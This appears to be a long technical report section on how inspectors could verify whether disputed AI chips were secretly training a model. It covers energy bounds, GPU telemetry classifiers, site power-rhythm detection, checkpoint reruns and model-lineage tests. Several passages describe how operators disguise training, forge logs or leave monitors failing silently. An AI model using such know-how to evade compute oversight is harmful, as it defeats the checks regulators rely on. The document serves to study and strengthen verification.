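With declared work in 16-bit numbers and hidden work in 8-bit numbers, the two limits meet at h = 0.42, where β is 1.16. The hidden work could then exceed everything the chips could have done in the declared format over the whole period. A matching electricity bill therefore proves nothing about how much hidden work the operator did. Even the 1.16 figure assumes that the inspector has confirmed the declared number format, which the bill doesn't show.

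The 1.16 figure is pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that a hidden operation uses the same energy as multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. A secret training run would also probably use 16-bit numbers, and Kimpson and colleagues calculate a worst case of 0.66 for hidden work in that format. For 6,000 H100s over sixty days, C_max is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so 0.66 of that would be roughly 2 × 10²⁵, twice the AI Act's threshold. This is only an illustration, because the tests used single A100s and nobody has worked out the limit for a whole site.

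The 0.41 figure comes from a cheating schedule that the team ran. In each ten-second window, an honest run did a fixed amount of declared work on data that took a lot of energy to process, then idled. A second run did the same work on data that took little energy and used the spare time and energy for 8-bit operations. The inspector accepted any run whose energy use was no more than three standard deviations above the honest average. With h at 0.216, the second run passed with hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity, nearly twice the declared work. It passed narrowly, and the hidden operations used almost as little energy as multiplying zeros, so the experiment didn't show that useful training could be hidden the same way. It did show that two very different amounts of computing can use the same total energy on real hardware.

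The lowest figure, 0.059, depends on several further conditions:

- The inspector runs the declared work again on its own hardware to measure its energy cost. If the result carries over closely to the operator's chips, β falls to 0.34.
- This helps only if the inspector knows the clock speed at which the operator ran the work. Otherwise β stays around 1.
- Hidden work has to cost at least as much energy per operation as two pieces of a real language model that the team measured. That brings β down to 0.071.
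- The chips have to stay loaded throughout, so that their overhead can't drop to that of a cold card. This gives 0.059.

Under all these conditions, the operator could still hide about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations on the 6,000 chips, which is well below the AI Act's threshold but enough to train a small model. The largest single improvement comes from an assumption about what the operator would want to hide, not from a measurement. Kimpson and colleagues say there is no deployable method yet for confirming the clock speed. In a dispute about past work, the inspector would need trustworthy clock readings from that time, so an old electricity bill alone can't get close to 0.059.

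A real site's bill is also a cruder measurement than the ones in these tests, which read energy from a counter on the chip. The bill includes cooling and losses in power conversion, and the operator can choose how to spread declared work among thousands of chips. A finely timed power trace may show signs of training that a monthly total does not, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* relies on the energy total to bound the size of the run and acknowledges that this bound is weak.

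The bill is more useful for disproving a claim that chips were idle. An idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts in the tests, compared with a limit of 400 watts under load, so power use consistent with 10,000 busy chips is strong evidence against a declaration that 6,000 of them sat unused. An operator with a low bill could also make a fairly good case that its chips did little. With h at zero, only the overhead term remains, and it comes to about 5 percent of capacity for hidden work as energy-intensive as the measured pieces of language model. A high bill can't show that the chips did only what the operator says.

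All of these limits assume that the declared work ran, which is what an inspector doubts when an operator says that its chips were serving customers. If it didn't run, the operator could have spent all of the energy and chip time attributed to it on something else. With the A100 figures, the first term of the formula then roughly doubles, from 2.1h to 4.3h, and the second limit rises from (1 − h)γ to γ. If the operator claims to have used at least about 40 percent of capacity, energy no longer restricts hidden 8-bit work at all. The inspector should therefore check that the declared queries ran, using customers' invoices or by rerunning a sample of the queries, before calculating anything from the electricity bill.

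## Can utilization telemetry tell training from other work?

A monthly electricity bill shows the total energy a site used but not how its power draw varied from second to second. That pattern differs between training and most other work, and modern data-center chips can report it. Telemetry from the disputed sixty days might therefore show which class of work the 6,000 chips did, which neither a job history nor an invoice reliably records. Four studies published in 2026 tested this idea with very good results, but in each one the researchers chose how often to take readings. Investigators in a dispute about past use have only the telemetry the cluster happened to save, which is usually much less than the studies collected.

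### Why training has a rhythm

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. Each step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update, which adjusts the model's parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much computation as running only the forward pass on it.

The update is short but looks unlike the rest of the step. The chip's power briefly drops, probably because the update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory instead of calculating with them. Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp recorded this for *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* and found that the update made training stand out more than anything else did.

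During training on a large cluster, the chips' power use also rises and falls together. Each chip handles part of the batch, so the chips must combine their results before updating the model, and all of them wait for the slowest. Power is high while they calculate and falls while they exchange data. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) relies on published measurements in which this cycle repeats about once a second, calculation takes up 55 to 80 percent of it, and power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange. With thousands of chips, the swing is big enough that data-center and grid operators treat it as an engineering problem.

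One job in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, the Princeton University monitoring study, shows how regular the pattern can be. The job ran on 16 GPUs and was probably training an AI model. For 12 hours, the GPUs were completely idle for one second in every seven, with almost no variation.

A service that answers customers has no such shared rhythm. At every step it adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones, so its workload keeps changing. Reading a prompt takes heavy calculation, while memory speed mostly limits how fast the service writes an answer, and the two kinds of work mix irregularly as requests arrive.

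The rhythm in power draw comes mainly from chips waiting for one another, so it almost disappears on a single chip. On one fully loaded A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the cycle changed power draw by only a few watts out of about 370. Studies of single chips therefore rely on other signs, such as the dip at each update.

### Nine counters read once a second

Programs on a server can read the state of its Nvidia chips through a software library called NVML (the NVIDIA Management Library). *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, by Robi Rahman of MIRI and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia, uses nine readings that are always available: how much of the time the chip and its memory were busy, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data flowing in and out over the link to the rest of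 the server. Taking these readings once a second doesn't slow the work. They also reveal nothing about a model's parameters or training data, which matters to companies that would refuse to show an inspector their code.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours in all, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-center chip. Of these, 867 runs were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. They split each run into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each window. They used these statistics to train a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees (here 400) vote on the answer. The classifier correctly labeled 98.2 percent of the windows as training or not, and it did nearly as well with 5-second windows. When they trained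 it without data from one GPU model and then tested it on that model, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99 percent.

Many of the 166 statistics describe change over time, because the level of activity alone is misleading. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training workloads that were deliberately hard to classify on an H100, and measured how much calculation each did per byte moved from memory. For 35 percent of them, the ratio fell in the range typical of training.

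They also disguised training runs, using 20 families of tactics over five rounds. After each round they retrained the classifier on the tactics it had seen and tested it on one they had held back. On average it was right 95.2 percent of the time against tactics that someone could devise without access to the classifier. Disguises designed with knowledge of its inner workings did better, and it detected only 43 percent of windows from one family and 87 percent from another. The 43 percent figure was for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Training that used several chips together was much harder to disguise, and the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of those windows.

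That is encouraging for a dispute over 6,000 chips, but no test went beyond eight chips in one server. Rahman and Tajdari also say they didn't test services with many simultaneous users, which is what the operator claims to have been running. A busy commercial service could look more like training, or less, than the inference runs in their collection.

All of these figures assume that the operator hasn't tampered with the counters. Rahman and Tajdari call for three protections against tampering: a way of reading the counters that the operator can't interfere with, a signed channel for sending the readings, and a check that the monitoring program is the approved version. An ordinary cluster's archive would have none of these. An outside power meter offers a partial check, because its readings should agree with the power the chips report. On a desktop computer running ordinary workloads, the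 researchers found that power at the wall socket rose by 0.97 watts for each watt the GPU reported. Some of the disguises also affected the wall reading, because they kept the computer's main processor busy. With these disguises, the machine drew 180 to 230 watts more than the GPU reported, compared with 68 to 80 watts more for ordinary AI and scientific work.

For cases where nobody can trust the counters, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes timing and memory measurements that reflect real activity even if the operator has modified the chip's software. An inspector would need to take these measurements while the work was running, so they can't settle disputes about past use.

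### A sensor the operator doesn't control

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the trust problem by measuring electric current directly. They clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200, a data-center GPU, and took 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 openly available language models, each running inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy in tests that used only language models absent from its training data. Keeping just one reading in 256 barely hurt the result, because AI work shows up mostly in changes in current slower than about 20,000 cycles a second.

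Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of disguised training. A classifier that had learned from other disguises caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the four disguises they tried. Disguised LoRA was again the hardest to detect, at 48 to 88 percent, but adding a rule that looked for the power dip at the optimizer update raised detection to at least 98 percent. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, so the tests didn't cover recordings made entirely between updates. All the recordings also came from one chip, so the results may not carry over to others.

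Both of these classifiers learn from examples of training, including the disguises that the researchers thought of. Kimpson's detector, which also used a probe on an H200, learned only from declared work (reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle). It raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unlike that work. In a day of recordings, it caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and the median delay in detecting them was 3 seconds. The detector gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

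One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but it indicates the scale of the problem. If each of 6,000 chips gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would have about 16,000 to check every day. Less than half an hour of those 8.8 hours was inference and the rest was idle, so the rate for a busy service is very uncertain. The model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters.

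An alarm from this detector means that work is undeclared, whether or not it is training. The detector was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during ordinary non-AI work that nobody had declared. In the dispute, the 6,000 chips had been declared idle, so the detector would have raised an alarm within seconds whether the operator had started a customer service or a forbidden training run. That would have exposed the false declaration on the first day, but the inspector would still have had to find out what the chips were doing.

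The method depends on recordings of declared work, called the reference, and Kimpson tested it with several deliberately flawed references. He used one set of recordings to teach the detector what was normal and another to decide how unusual a reading had to be to trigger an alarm. When he left idle chips out of both sets, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time, which any inspector would have noticed. When he left them out of only the first set, the idle readings in the second raised the alarm threshold, and the detector missed all 188 episodes without raising a single alarm on declared work.

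A monitor also failed silently when training made up about 5 percent of the reference recordings that set its alarm level. It could no longer detect one kind of hidden training. An inspector can guard against this by watching the operator make the recordings and later running some known training to see whether the alarm sounds. Running known training exposed the monitor that had missed all 188 episodes, but not the contaminated one, which still caught ordinary training and missed only the training that looked most like declared work.

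A probe also has to be in place before the work begins. If nobody had clamped one to the 6,000 chips, a later inspection could not recover the missing measurements.

### Finding the rhythm of a whole site

One meter on a building's power supply is much easier to install than thousands of probes, and an inspector can own it. Kimpson and colleagues asked whether such a meter could detect the once-a-second cycle. The cycle drifts because an overheating chip or a congested network link slows the whole run for seconds or hours, so a method that looks for a fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. In their tests, such a method found 98 percent of steady runs, but only 23 percent when the frequency typically varied by 0.4 cycles a second.

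They instead used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a faint, drifting tone. It cuts a five-minute power recording into overlapping 16-second frames. In each frame it measures how far each frequency stands out from the typical level, and then it searches for the best slowly changing path from frame to frame:

score = (total contrast along the path − λ × total frequency steps) / number of frames

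Contrast is the logarithm of the power at a frequency divided by the median power across the search band in that frame. A step is a move to a neighboring frequency bin, 0.0625 cycles per second away, and λ, set to 1, is the penalty for each step. A real training rhythm scores high even when its frequency drifts, while the irregular power draw of a customer-facing service scores low because no single path stays strong for long.

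At a threshold that would falsely flag 1 percent of recordings without a large training run, the method found at least 96 percent of undisguised runs. It still caught every run when training made up only a fifth of the AI load, so it should easily detect training on the 6,000 chips, which are three-fifths of the cluster.

Those results come entirely from simulated data. The team based the training part of the simulation on published measurements, but designed the inference part themselves and did not check it against recordings of a real service. They expect false alarms from other periodic activity, including bulk inference, some simulation programs and the chips' own power-management circuits. A real training run may also cycle more slowly than expected. The seven-second cycle at Princeton has a frequency well below those they searched. They could extend the search, but that would require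 longer frames.

In the dispute, 4,000 of the chips were training an approved model, so the site's power draw should show a training rhythm whatever the other 6,000 were doing. To show that those chips were training too, the inspector would need to find a second rhythm that drifted separately from the first. Even then, as Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge, the rhythm alone wouldn't show which run it belonged to or how large that run was.

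### What it costs to hide

An operator can make training harder to recognize, but so far this has always slowed the training. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by between 28 and 69 percent.

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight approaches against the site meter, and only one hid much from their detector. In its strongest form, it hid up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings and did not reduce processing speed. But the model learned less from each piece of text, so the operator needed 93 percent more computing to get the same result. At that rate, the 6,000 chips would need the full sixty days to finish what an undisguised run could do in 31. The 93 percent figure comes from a model with 30 million parameters and could be higher or lower for a frontier model.

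Longer observation helps the inspector because training has to stay hidden the whole time. Over a simulated day, the detector caught 87 percent of runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. But for about one run in eight, the evidence didn't build up, and on average watching for longer would not have helped. The disguise would probably be too expensive for a company that wants to train a competitive model cheaply, though a state set on building a forbidden model might accept the expense.

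### What an ordinary archive keeps

The methods above use at least one reading a second. Kimpson and colleagues found that the site meter must take at least two, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, or with one-second averages, detection fell to about a third. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter doesn't filter out faster changes before sampling. With a sharp filter, it would need about 3.4 readings a second.

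Monitoring software keeps far less by default. Operators commonly pair Nvidia's data-center monitoring tools with Prometheus, an open-source system that collects and stores readings. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter*, the manual for the program that makes the chips' readings available, gives a default collection interval of 30 seconds. By default, Prometheus fetches new readings only once a minute, so it would never store half of them, and it keeps what it stores for only 15 days. An inspector who arrived on the last day of the disputed period would find readings for its final quarter, and one who arrived two weeks later would find almost nothing. An operator could truthfully say it has no telemetry to show, so a missing archive isn't suspicious in itself.

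A formula shows how much of a rhythm survives when a meter averages its readings:

share of the swing that survives = |sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Here f is the number of cycles per second and τ is the length of the averaging window in seconds. When the window covers many cycles, the highs and lows cancel. The table applies the formula to a rhythm of 0.9 cycles per second at the intervals that real systems use.

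| Interval | Where it is in use | Share of the swing left after averaging over the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | Princeton's research tool; MIT's SuperCloud | 99 percent |
| 0.5 seconds | Longest average that the site-meter method tolerates | 70 percent |
| 1 second | Rahman and Tajdari's readings | 11 percent |
| 15 seconds | Alibaba's 2020 trace | At most 2.4 percent |
| 30 seconds | Default for Nvidia's exporter | At most 1.2 percent |
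| 1 minute | Default for Prometheus | At most 0.6 percent |
| 100 seconds | Microsoft's Philly and SenseTime's Helios traces | At most 0.4 percent |

If an H100 draws 700 watts while calculating and 490 while exchanging data, averaging its power readings over one minute shrinks the 210-watt swing to little more than a watt. An inspector couldn't distinguish that from ordinary variation.

The default system, however, stores a snapshot each minute instead of an average, so it captures only one moment out of about 60 cycles. The snapshots might show that power varies, but they can't show that it varies regularly. They are also slightly blurred, because each reading covers a short period. Nvidia's code, in a copy kept by Google's open-source browser project, Chromium, defines the utilization counter as having a sample period of between a sixth of a second and a second. The standard power reading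 on an H100 is an average over one second.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could work with one reading a second because it used nine counters and many signs besides the rhythm. They didn't test one reading a minute. At that rate, each of their 30-second windows would contain at most one reading, which is too few to calculate any of the statistics that describe change within a window.

A coarse archive still shows whether chips were busy and how much memory they used. Memory use is often steady for hours in training. The archive may also show hundreds of chips stopping and restarting together after a failure. One would expect this in a large training run, whereas copies of a customer-facing service should mostly fail one at a time. The four studies don't measure how reliably these signs distinguish training from customer-facing services.

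Energy readings are especially useful when telemetry is sampled infrequently. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) collected telemetry once a minute for four weeks from a cluster of 52 servers with four H100s each. They calculated the chips' power from a counter that continuously adds up energy use, so the difference between two readings includes all the energy used between them. An inspector could use the same counter to test a claim that chips were idle.

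Clusters can keep better telemetry archives. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* used readings taken every second on a large academic cluster and matched them with Slurm jobs through timestamps and allocation records. The Princeton tool took ten readings a second, used less than 1 percent of one processor core, and produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per server per day.

The Princeton project also shows that the readings need to be matched to jobs. The tool ran for several months, but the researchers could analyze only the last ten days because they didn't know exactly which job was on which chip before then. By default, NVIDIA's exporter doesn't attach Kubernetes pod names to its readings, so an operator could have a perfect record of a chip's power and be unable to connect it to any job.

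Gaps and strange values in the telemetry can also have innocent causes. The academic cluster let users opt out of data collection for their jobs, which would leave gaps in the archive. The sample output in Nvidia's manual includes a memory temperature of about nine quintillion degrees, a placeholder that means the chip doesn't support the reading.

### How much a flag proves

Suppose an inspector does get a good archive and runs Rahman and Tajdari's classifier over 1,000 jobs, 10 of which were undeclared training. The classifier's recall, the share of real training it flags, is 98.9 percent, and its false-positive rate, the share of other work it flags by mistake, is 3.06 percent. It would flag 9.9 of the 10 training jobs on average, and 30.3 of the other 990:

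share of flags that are correct = 9.9 / (9.9 + 30.3) ≈ 25 percent

Only about one flag in four would be correct, even though the classifier is about 98 percent accurate, because there are so many more innocent jobs to flag by mistake. If all ten training jobs were disguised as well as the hardest cases, of which the classifier detected 43 percent, it would flag about four of them, and roughly one flag in eight would be correct.

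The published error rates apply to 30-second windows, but the example applies them to whole jobs. A day-long job has thousands of windows. If errors were independent, a majority vote across a job's windows would eliminate nearly all the mistakes. But mistakes probably cluster, because an unusual inference job is likely to look unusual all day. If the classifier misread one large customer-facing service, it could produce false flags for weeks. An inspector would therefore need error rates measured on whole jobs, preferably on the same cluster, and Rahman and Tajdari don't report these.

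Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false accusations but misses more training. It is better to use the flags to choose which jobs to check in other ways. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about nine in ten of the jobs flagged by both would be real training. Another classifier using the same readings would probably repeat many of the first one's errors, so the second test should use different evidence, such as customers' invoices.

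A flag on the 6,000 disputed chips would mean more than one from routine screening, because the inspector already has a reason for suspicion. If the inspector initially thought the chips were equally likely to have been training or serving customers, a flag at the published error rates would raise the probability of training to 97 percent. That probability depends heavily on the starting estimate, which comes from the other evidence. The inspector should state the estimate openly because the operator will certainly dispute it.

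At these rates, nearly every unflagged job in the example would be something other than training, if nobody had disguised any jobs. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that training and inference will become harder to tell apart as they converge. This has partly happened already in reinforcement learning, so telemetry could correctly show inference on chips whose work was part of a training run.

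## What do stored checkpoints prove, and what does their absence prove?

Good telemetry may show that chips were training something, but a checkpoint is the model itself, saved partway through training. If the operator of the 6,000 disputed chips says the chips were fine-tuning an approved model, that model's checkpoints are the most direct support it can offer. If the operator says the chips were serving customers, it may point out that the site holds no checkpoints from those weeks, but this is much weaker evidence.

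### What the file contains

A checkpoint has to contain everything the training software needs to resume after a crash. Most of the file is the weights and the state of the optimizer that adjusts them. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients (which indicate the direction to adjust it) and one of their squares. The file also has to include a step counter, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generators. These take up almost no space, but without them the software can't resume the run exactly.

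A released model normally contains only the weights, often stored at lower precision. People can run or fine-tune it, but they can't resume the original training from it. Finding a copy on a server is poor evidence of who trained the model, because anyone can download an openly available one.

In a common setup, each weight and each of its two averages takes 4 bytes, so a full checkpoint needs 12 bytes per parameter:

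| Parameters | Released model at 2 bytes each | Full checkpoint at 12 bytes each | 100 full checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 84 GB | 8.4 TB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 840 GB | 84 TB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 12 TB | 1,200 TB |

An inspector can therefore compare a list of checkpoints with a storage bill. If the operator lists 100 full checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model but the cloud provider billed for only 20 TB that month, the list is wrong, or most of the files contain weights without the optimizer state. If the operator says it trained only a 7-billion-parameter model but its storage grew by 84 TB, it needs to explain what else it was saving.

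Storage bills are only a rough check on how much checkpoint data was kept. Cloud companies usually charge by the gigabyte-month, so 84 TB kept for three days looks the same on the bill as 8.4 TB kept for thirty. Training data also takes up storage, and 15 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each come to 60 TB. An operator that stores files on its own disks gets no storage bill, and its disk-usage records are internal logs too.

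### What a dated series supports

A series of checkpoints with rising step counts and slowly changing weights is good evidence that somebody trained a model. It also shows roughly how much training took place. Multiplying the step count by the number of tokens per step gives the tokens processed, and multiplying that by six times the number of parameters gives the total number of operations.

Suppose the operator produces 100 checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. That training needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3.5 million H100-hours at half of peak speed. The disputed chips had 8.64 million hours available, so even a perfect series of checkpoints would leave more than 5 million hours unexplained. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 billion tokens would take only about 24,000 H100-hours, so the operator would need more than 350 such runs to account for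 all 8.64 million hours.

The order of checkpoints is easier to establish than their dates, because the model's error on text it hasn't seen should fall from one checkpoint to the next, and neighboring checkpoints should resemble each other more than distant ones. An administrator can reset the date on a file, so the date is unreliable unless an outsider received a fingerprint of the file at the time.

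A checkpoint doesn't prove which chips produced it, since the operator could have copied the files from another site. The inspector should compare the checkpoints with the job history, where each restart of a large job should match a checkpoint saved before the fault.

### Why missing files prove little

Engineers routinely delete old checkpoints. Saving a 70-billion-parameter model every hour for sixty days would produce 1,440 files and about 1,200 TB of data, so teams usually keep only the last few, in case of a crash, and an occasional milestone. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for proving that training was honest, and even there the trainer records a fingerprint of each batch of checkpoints, keeps the few that the checker picks at random, and deletes the rest.

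An empty storage system doesn't show that no training took place, either. The finished model is a single file, and even the full 840 GB checkpoint fits on a portable drive. An operator that had trained a forbidden model would have good reason to move it elsewhere.

Missing checkpoints are more suspicious when the operator says the cluster was used for a particular training run. Hardware faults interrupt large jobs so often that developers save checkpoints throughout a run lasting weeks, so the claimed run should have produced some. The team may have abandoned the run and deleted them, but it should then be able to show other evidence of the project, such as evaluation results or a record of the deletion.

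### Running part of the training again

If the files do exist, an inspector can test them by re-execution. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, worked out a procedure for this. They mainly wanted to settle disputes about who had trained a stolen model, but an inspector could follow the same steps:

1. The operator hands over checkpoints saved at regular intervals, the training settings, a list of the examples used at each step and fingerprints of those examples.
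2. The inspector checks that the first checkpoint looks like random starting weights. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
3. The inspector picks two successive checkpoints and loads the earlier one.
4. The inspector runs the same code on the same examples, in the same order, for the number of steps between the two.
5. The inspector measures how far the result is from the later checkpoint and accepts it if the difference is within a set tolerance.

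The tolerance is necessary because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and the differences build up. Two complete training runs with the same settings won't end with identical weights, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that a short segment from a fixed starting point is reproducible apart from small rounding differences. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a measure that allows for how much the weights moved:

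error = distance between the rerun result and the recorded result / average distance that the two moved from the starting checkpoint

An error near zero means the rerun's result almost exactly matches the recorded one. An error near one means the two results are about as far from each other as either is from its starting point.

*OVIG* (2026), which proposes replay checks for companies that outsource the later stages of training, lists what the inspector needs from the operator: the starting checkpoint, the dataset, the order of the batches, the optimizer, the sources of randomness and the numerical settings. An operator that kept the checkpoints but lost the data order can't offer this test. The inspector also needs suitable chips. With 100 checkpoints of the 70-billion-parameter model, replaying each segment takes about 35,000 H100-hours, or a day and a half on 1,000 chips. Choi and colleagues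 suggest that the operator could rerun a chosen segment itself, saving checkpoints more often. The inspector could then repeat the process on ever shorter segments until one is small enough to check independently.

Few operators would hand over their code, data and unreleased models. Scher and Thiergart propose that the inspector rerun workloads in a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets, though they say this would be difficult.

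A successful rerun shows that the recorded steps lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not when or where the operator carried them out, or what else its chips were doing.

### Training logs that pass without the training

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a convincing log would take at least as much work as training the model. Nguyen and colleagues note in their literature review that later researchers found ways to produce logs that passed the checks with less work. A log that passes the original checks therefore doesn't prove that the claimed training took place.

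An inspector also faces a more capable opponent than the thief in a stolen-model dispute. The thief doesn't have the original training records and wants to avoid the cost of training. An operator hiding a forbidden run has the true records and, as Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, might gladly spend twice the original cost on false records that pass inspection.

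Choi and colleagues tried to make false records harder to construct and to verify which data the operator had used, a goal they call proof-of-training-data. In their first measure, the trainer combines fingerprints of every training example into one number, which determines the starting weights and the data order. Changing a single bit of the data changes both, so nobody can choose starting weights or a data order to fit a model that already exists. But the trainer has to do this before the run begins, so an operator that trained in the ordinary way can't add this protection when a dispute arises.

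Their second measure uses the fact that models briefly memorize what they have just seen. For each example, the inspector calculates:

memorization = average error on unseen text − error on the example

The score for a training example is typically highest at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on it, and then it fades. Invented checkpoints lack this pattern. If an operator joins two separate runs and presents them as one, the second run's checkpoints show no memorization of the first run's data. Choi and colleagues confirmed this on a 124-million-parameter model and found a stronger effect in larger models, up to 1 billion parameters. Testing 1 percent of the data would take about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training.

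Memorization tests can't find training on undeclared data, because the inspector doesn't know which text to look for. In the experiments, rerunning a segment did reveal it, even when the extra data made up only 5 percent of that segment. The inspector still has to rerun the right segment, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could go undetected. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because nobody knows the training data in advance.

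### Where these methods stand in 2026

Recent results strengthen the case for rerunning segments instead of relying on training statistics. Nguyen and colleagues trained small models of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters and tried to detect invented runs from figures logged at each step, such as the size of the gradients. None of the statistical detectors they tested could tell a made-up run that reused genuine figures from an honest one. Rerunning segments did catch such runs, at a predictable rate:

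chance of catching a false record ≥ 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

An inspector can check for segments that the operator made up by rerunning a random sample, chosen after the operator can no longer change the files. If a tenth of the segments are false, rerunning 22 gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that checks training while it happens, which avoids most of the storage and rerunning otherwise needed. The software records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, immediately reruns about 1 percent of updates, and writes the results to a signed record. It caught undeclared and missing data at nearly every level that could meaningfully corrupt a model. On a 2-billion-parameter model, it added at most 19 percent to training time and 11 percent to memory use. The fast version assumes that the trainer can't tamper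 with the recording program, which is a large assumption if the trainer is a state.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to rerun anything or reveal the model, but they don't all certify the same thing. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a paper on the overhead of such proofs, distinguishes proofs that cover every update from those that take less computation and certify a single property of the result. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes the second kind. Its proof would show an auditor that a fixed set of weights reaches a claimed score on given text, but a model trained on forbidden data could reach that score too. Proofs of every update would address that, but Liu and Sharma consider them too slow, citing a system that takes just under a second per update for 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, one update of a 70-billion-parameter model would take almost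 two hours, and training takes many thousands of updates.

Baker and colleagues still list detecting code and data built to fool partial reruns as an open problem. These methods can expose many false accounts of a training run, but no one has shown that any of them can stop a determined state from giving one.

### Snapshots taken by the chips

All of these methods start with files the operator chooses to present, whereas Shavit's 2023 proposal starts with a record the operator doesn't control. Each chip's built-in software would pause at random moments, copy the part of the model in its memory to storage, and log a fingerprint of the copy. Random timing would keep the operator from loading an innocent model just before a snapshot. The operator would also have to keep a full training record, including checkpoints, for every model it trained. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips,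 read the fingerprints, and ask for the training record that explains each one. They would then check the records by rerunning segments on chips that both sides trust.

Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors need to sample in each period:

s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))) × Tₘ / T

- s is the number of chips to inspect.
- p is the desired probability of catching a forbidden run.
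- H is the limit on operations. The guarantee covers runs of at least 2H, because snapshots from before the limit prove nothing.
- a is the number of operations a chip can do in a day.
- C is the number of chips the operator owns.
- T is the length of the run, and Tₘ the time between inspections, both in days.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.

Inspectors who visit monthly would need to check about six chips each time for a 90 percent chance of detection, assuming an operator with 10,000 H100s, a limit of 10²⁵ operations, a year-long run and one snapshot per chip every ten days. The 6,000 disputed chips would be easier to catch because they are more than half the cluster. The chance that six chips picked at random would all come from the other 4,000 is about 0.4 percent.

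Snapshots could also help an honest operator show that its chips were running inference. Shavit suggests that inspectors could check this in a similar way, by matching snapshots to a finished model. A model serving customers has fixed weights, so snapshots taken weeks apart should all match parts of the same model. In training, the weights change at every step. They also change regularly on chips that generate attempts for reinforcement learning, which telemetry may label as inference. Snapshots might therefore distinguish serving customers from generating these attempts, which look the same in most other records. They would not distinguish serving customers from using a fixed model to write training data for another model.

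Under this scheme, a missing checkpoint would count as evidence. A fingerprint on a chip shows that some model was there, and an operator that can't produce a matching training record would have to explain why. In an ordinary cluster, nothing outside the operator's files shows which models existed.

No ordinary cluster keeps these logs, and many chips already in use lack the security features the scheme depends on. Shavit also found no simple way for a chip to distinguish training from other heavy work such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt. An operator could then claim that the disputed chips were exempt.

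### Whether one model descends from another

If an operator says it only fine-tuned an approved model, the inspector can test that claim without the training data or the code. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares the weights of two models. Each layer of a model has thousands of internal units, and the random starting weights determine their order. Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves their order unchanged. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are related, the paired units appear in nearly the same order in both, and if they aren't, the order is random.

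Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 openly available models and identified all 69 related pairs. It worked even on a model trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the original amount. It also confirmed that a leaked model from the French company Mistral was derived from Meta's Llama 2.

Someone can defeat this version by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its answers. A second version first lines up the units by how they respond to text. It still recognized related models after such changes and after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch, but it doesn't give exact error rates.

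If the operator's file is unrelated to the approved model, the fine-tuning claim is false. A match supports the claim but doesn't show how much computing the fine-tuning took or when it happened. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they began from separate random weights, even if one learned from the other's output. If the operator had run the approved model on the 6,000 chips to write training text for a new model, the test would find the two unrelated.

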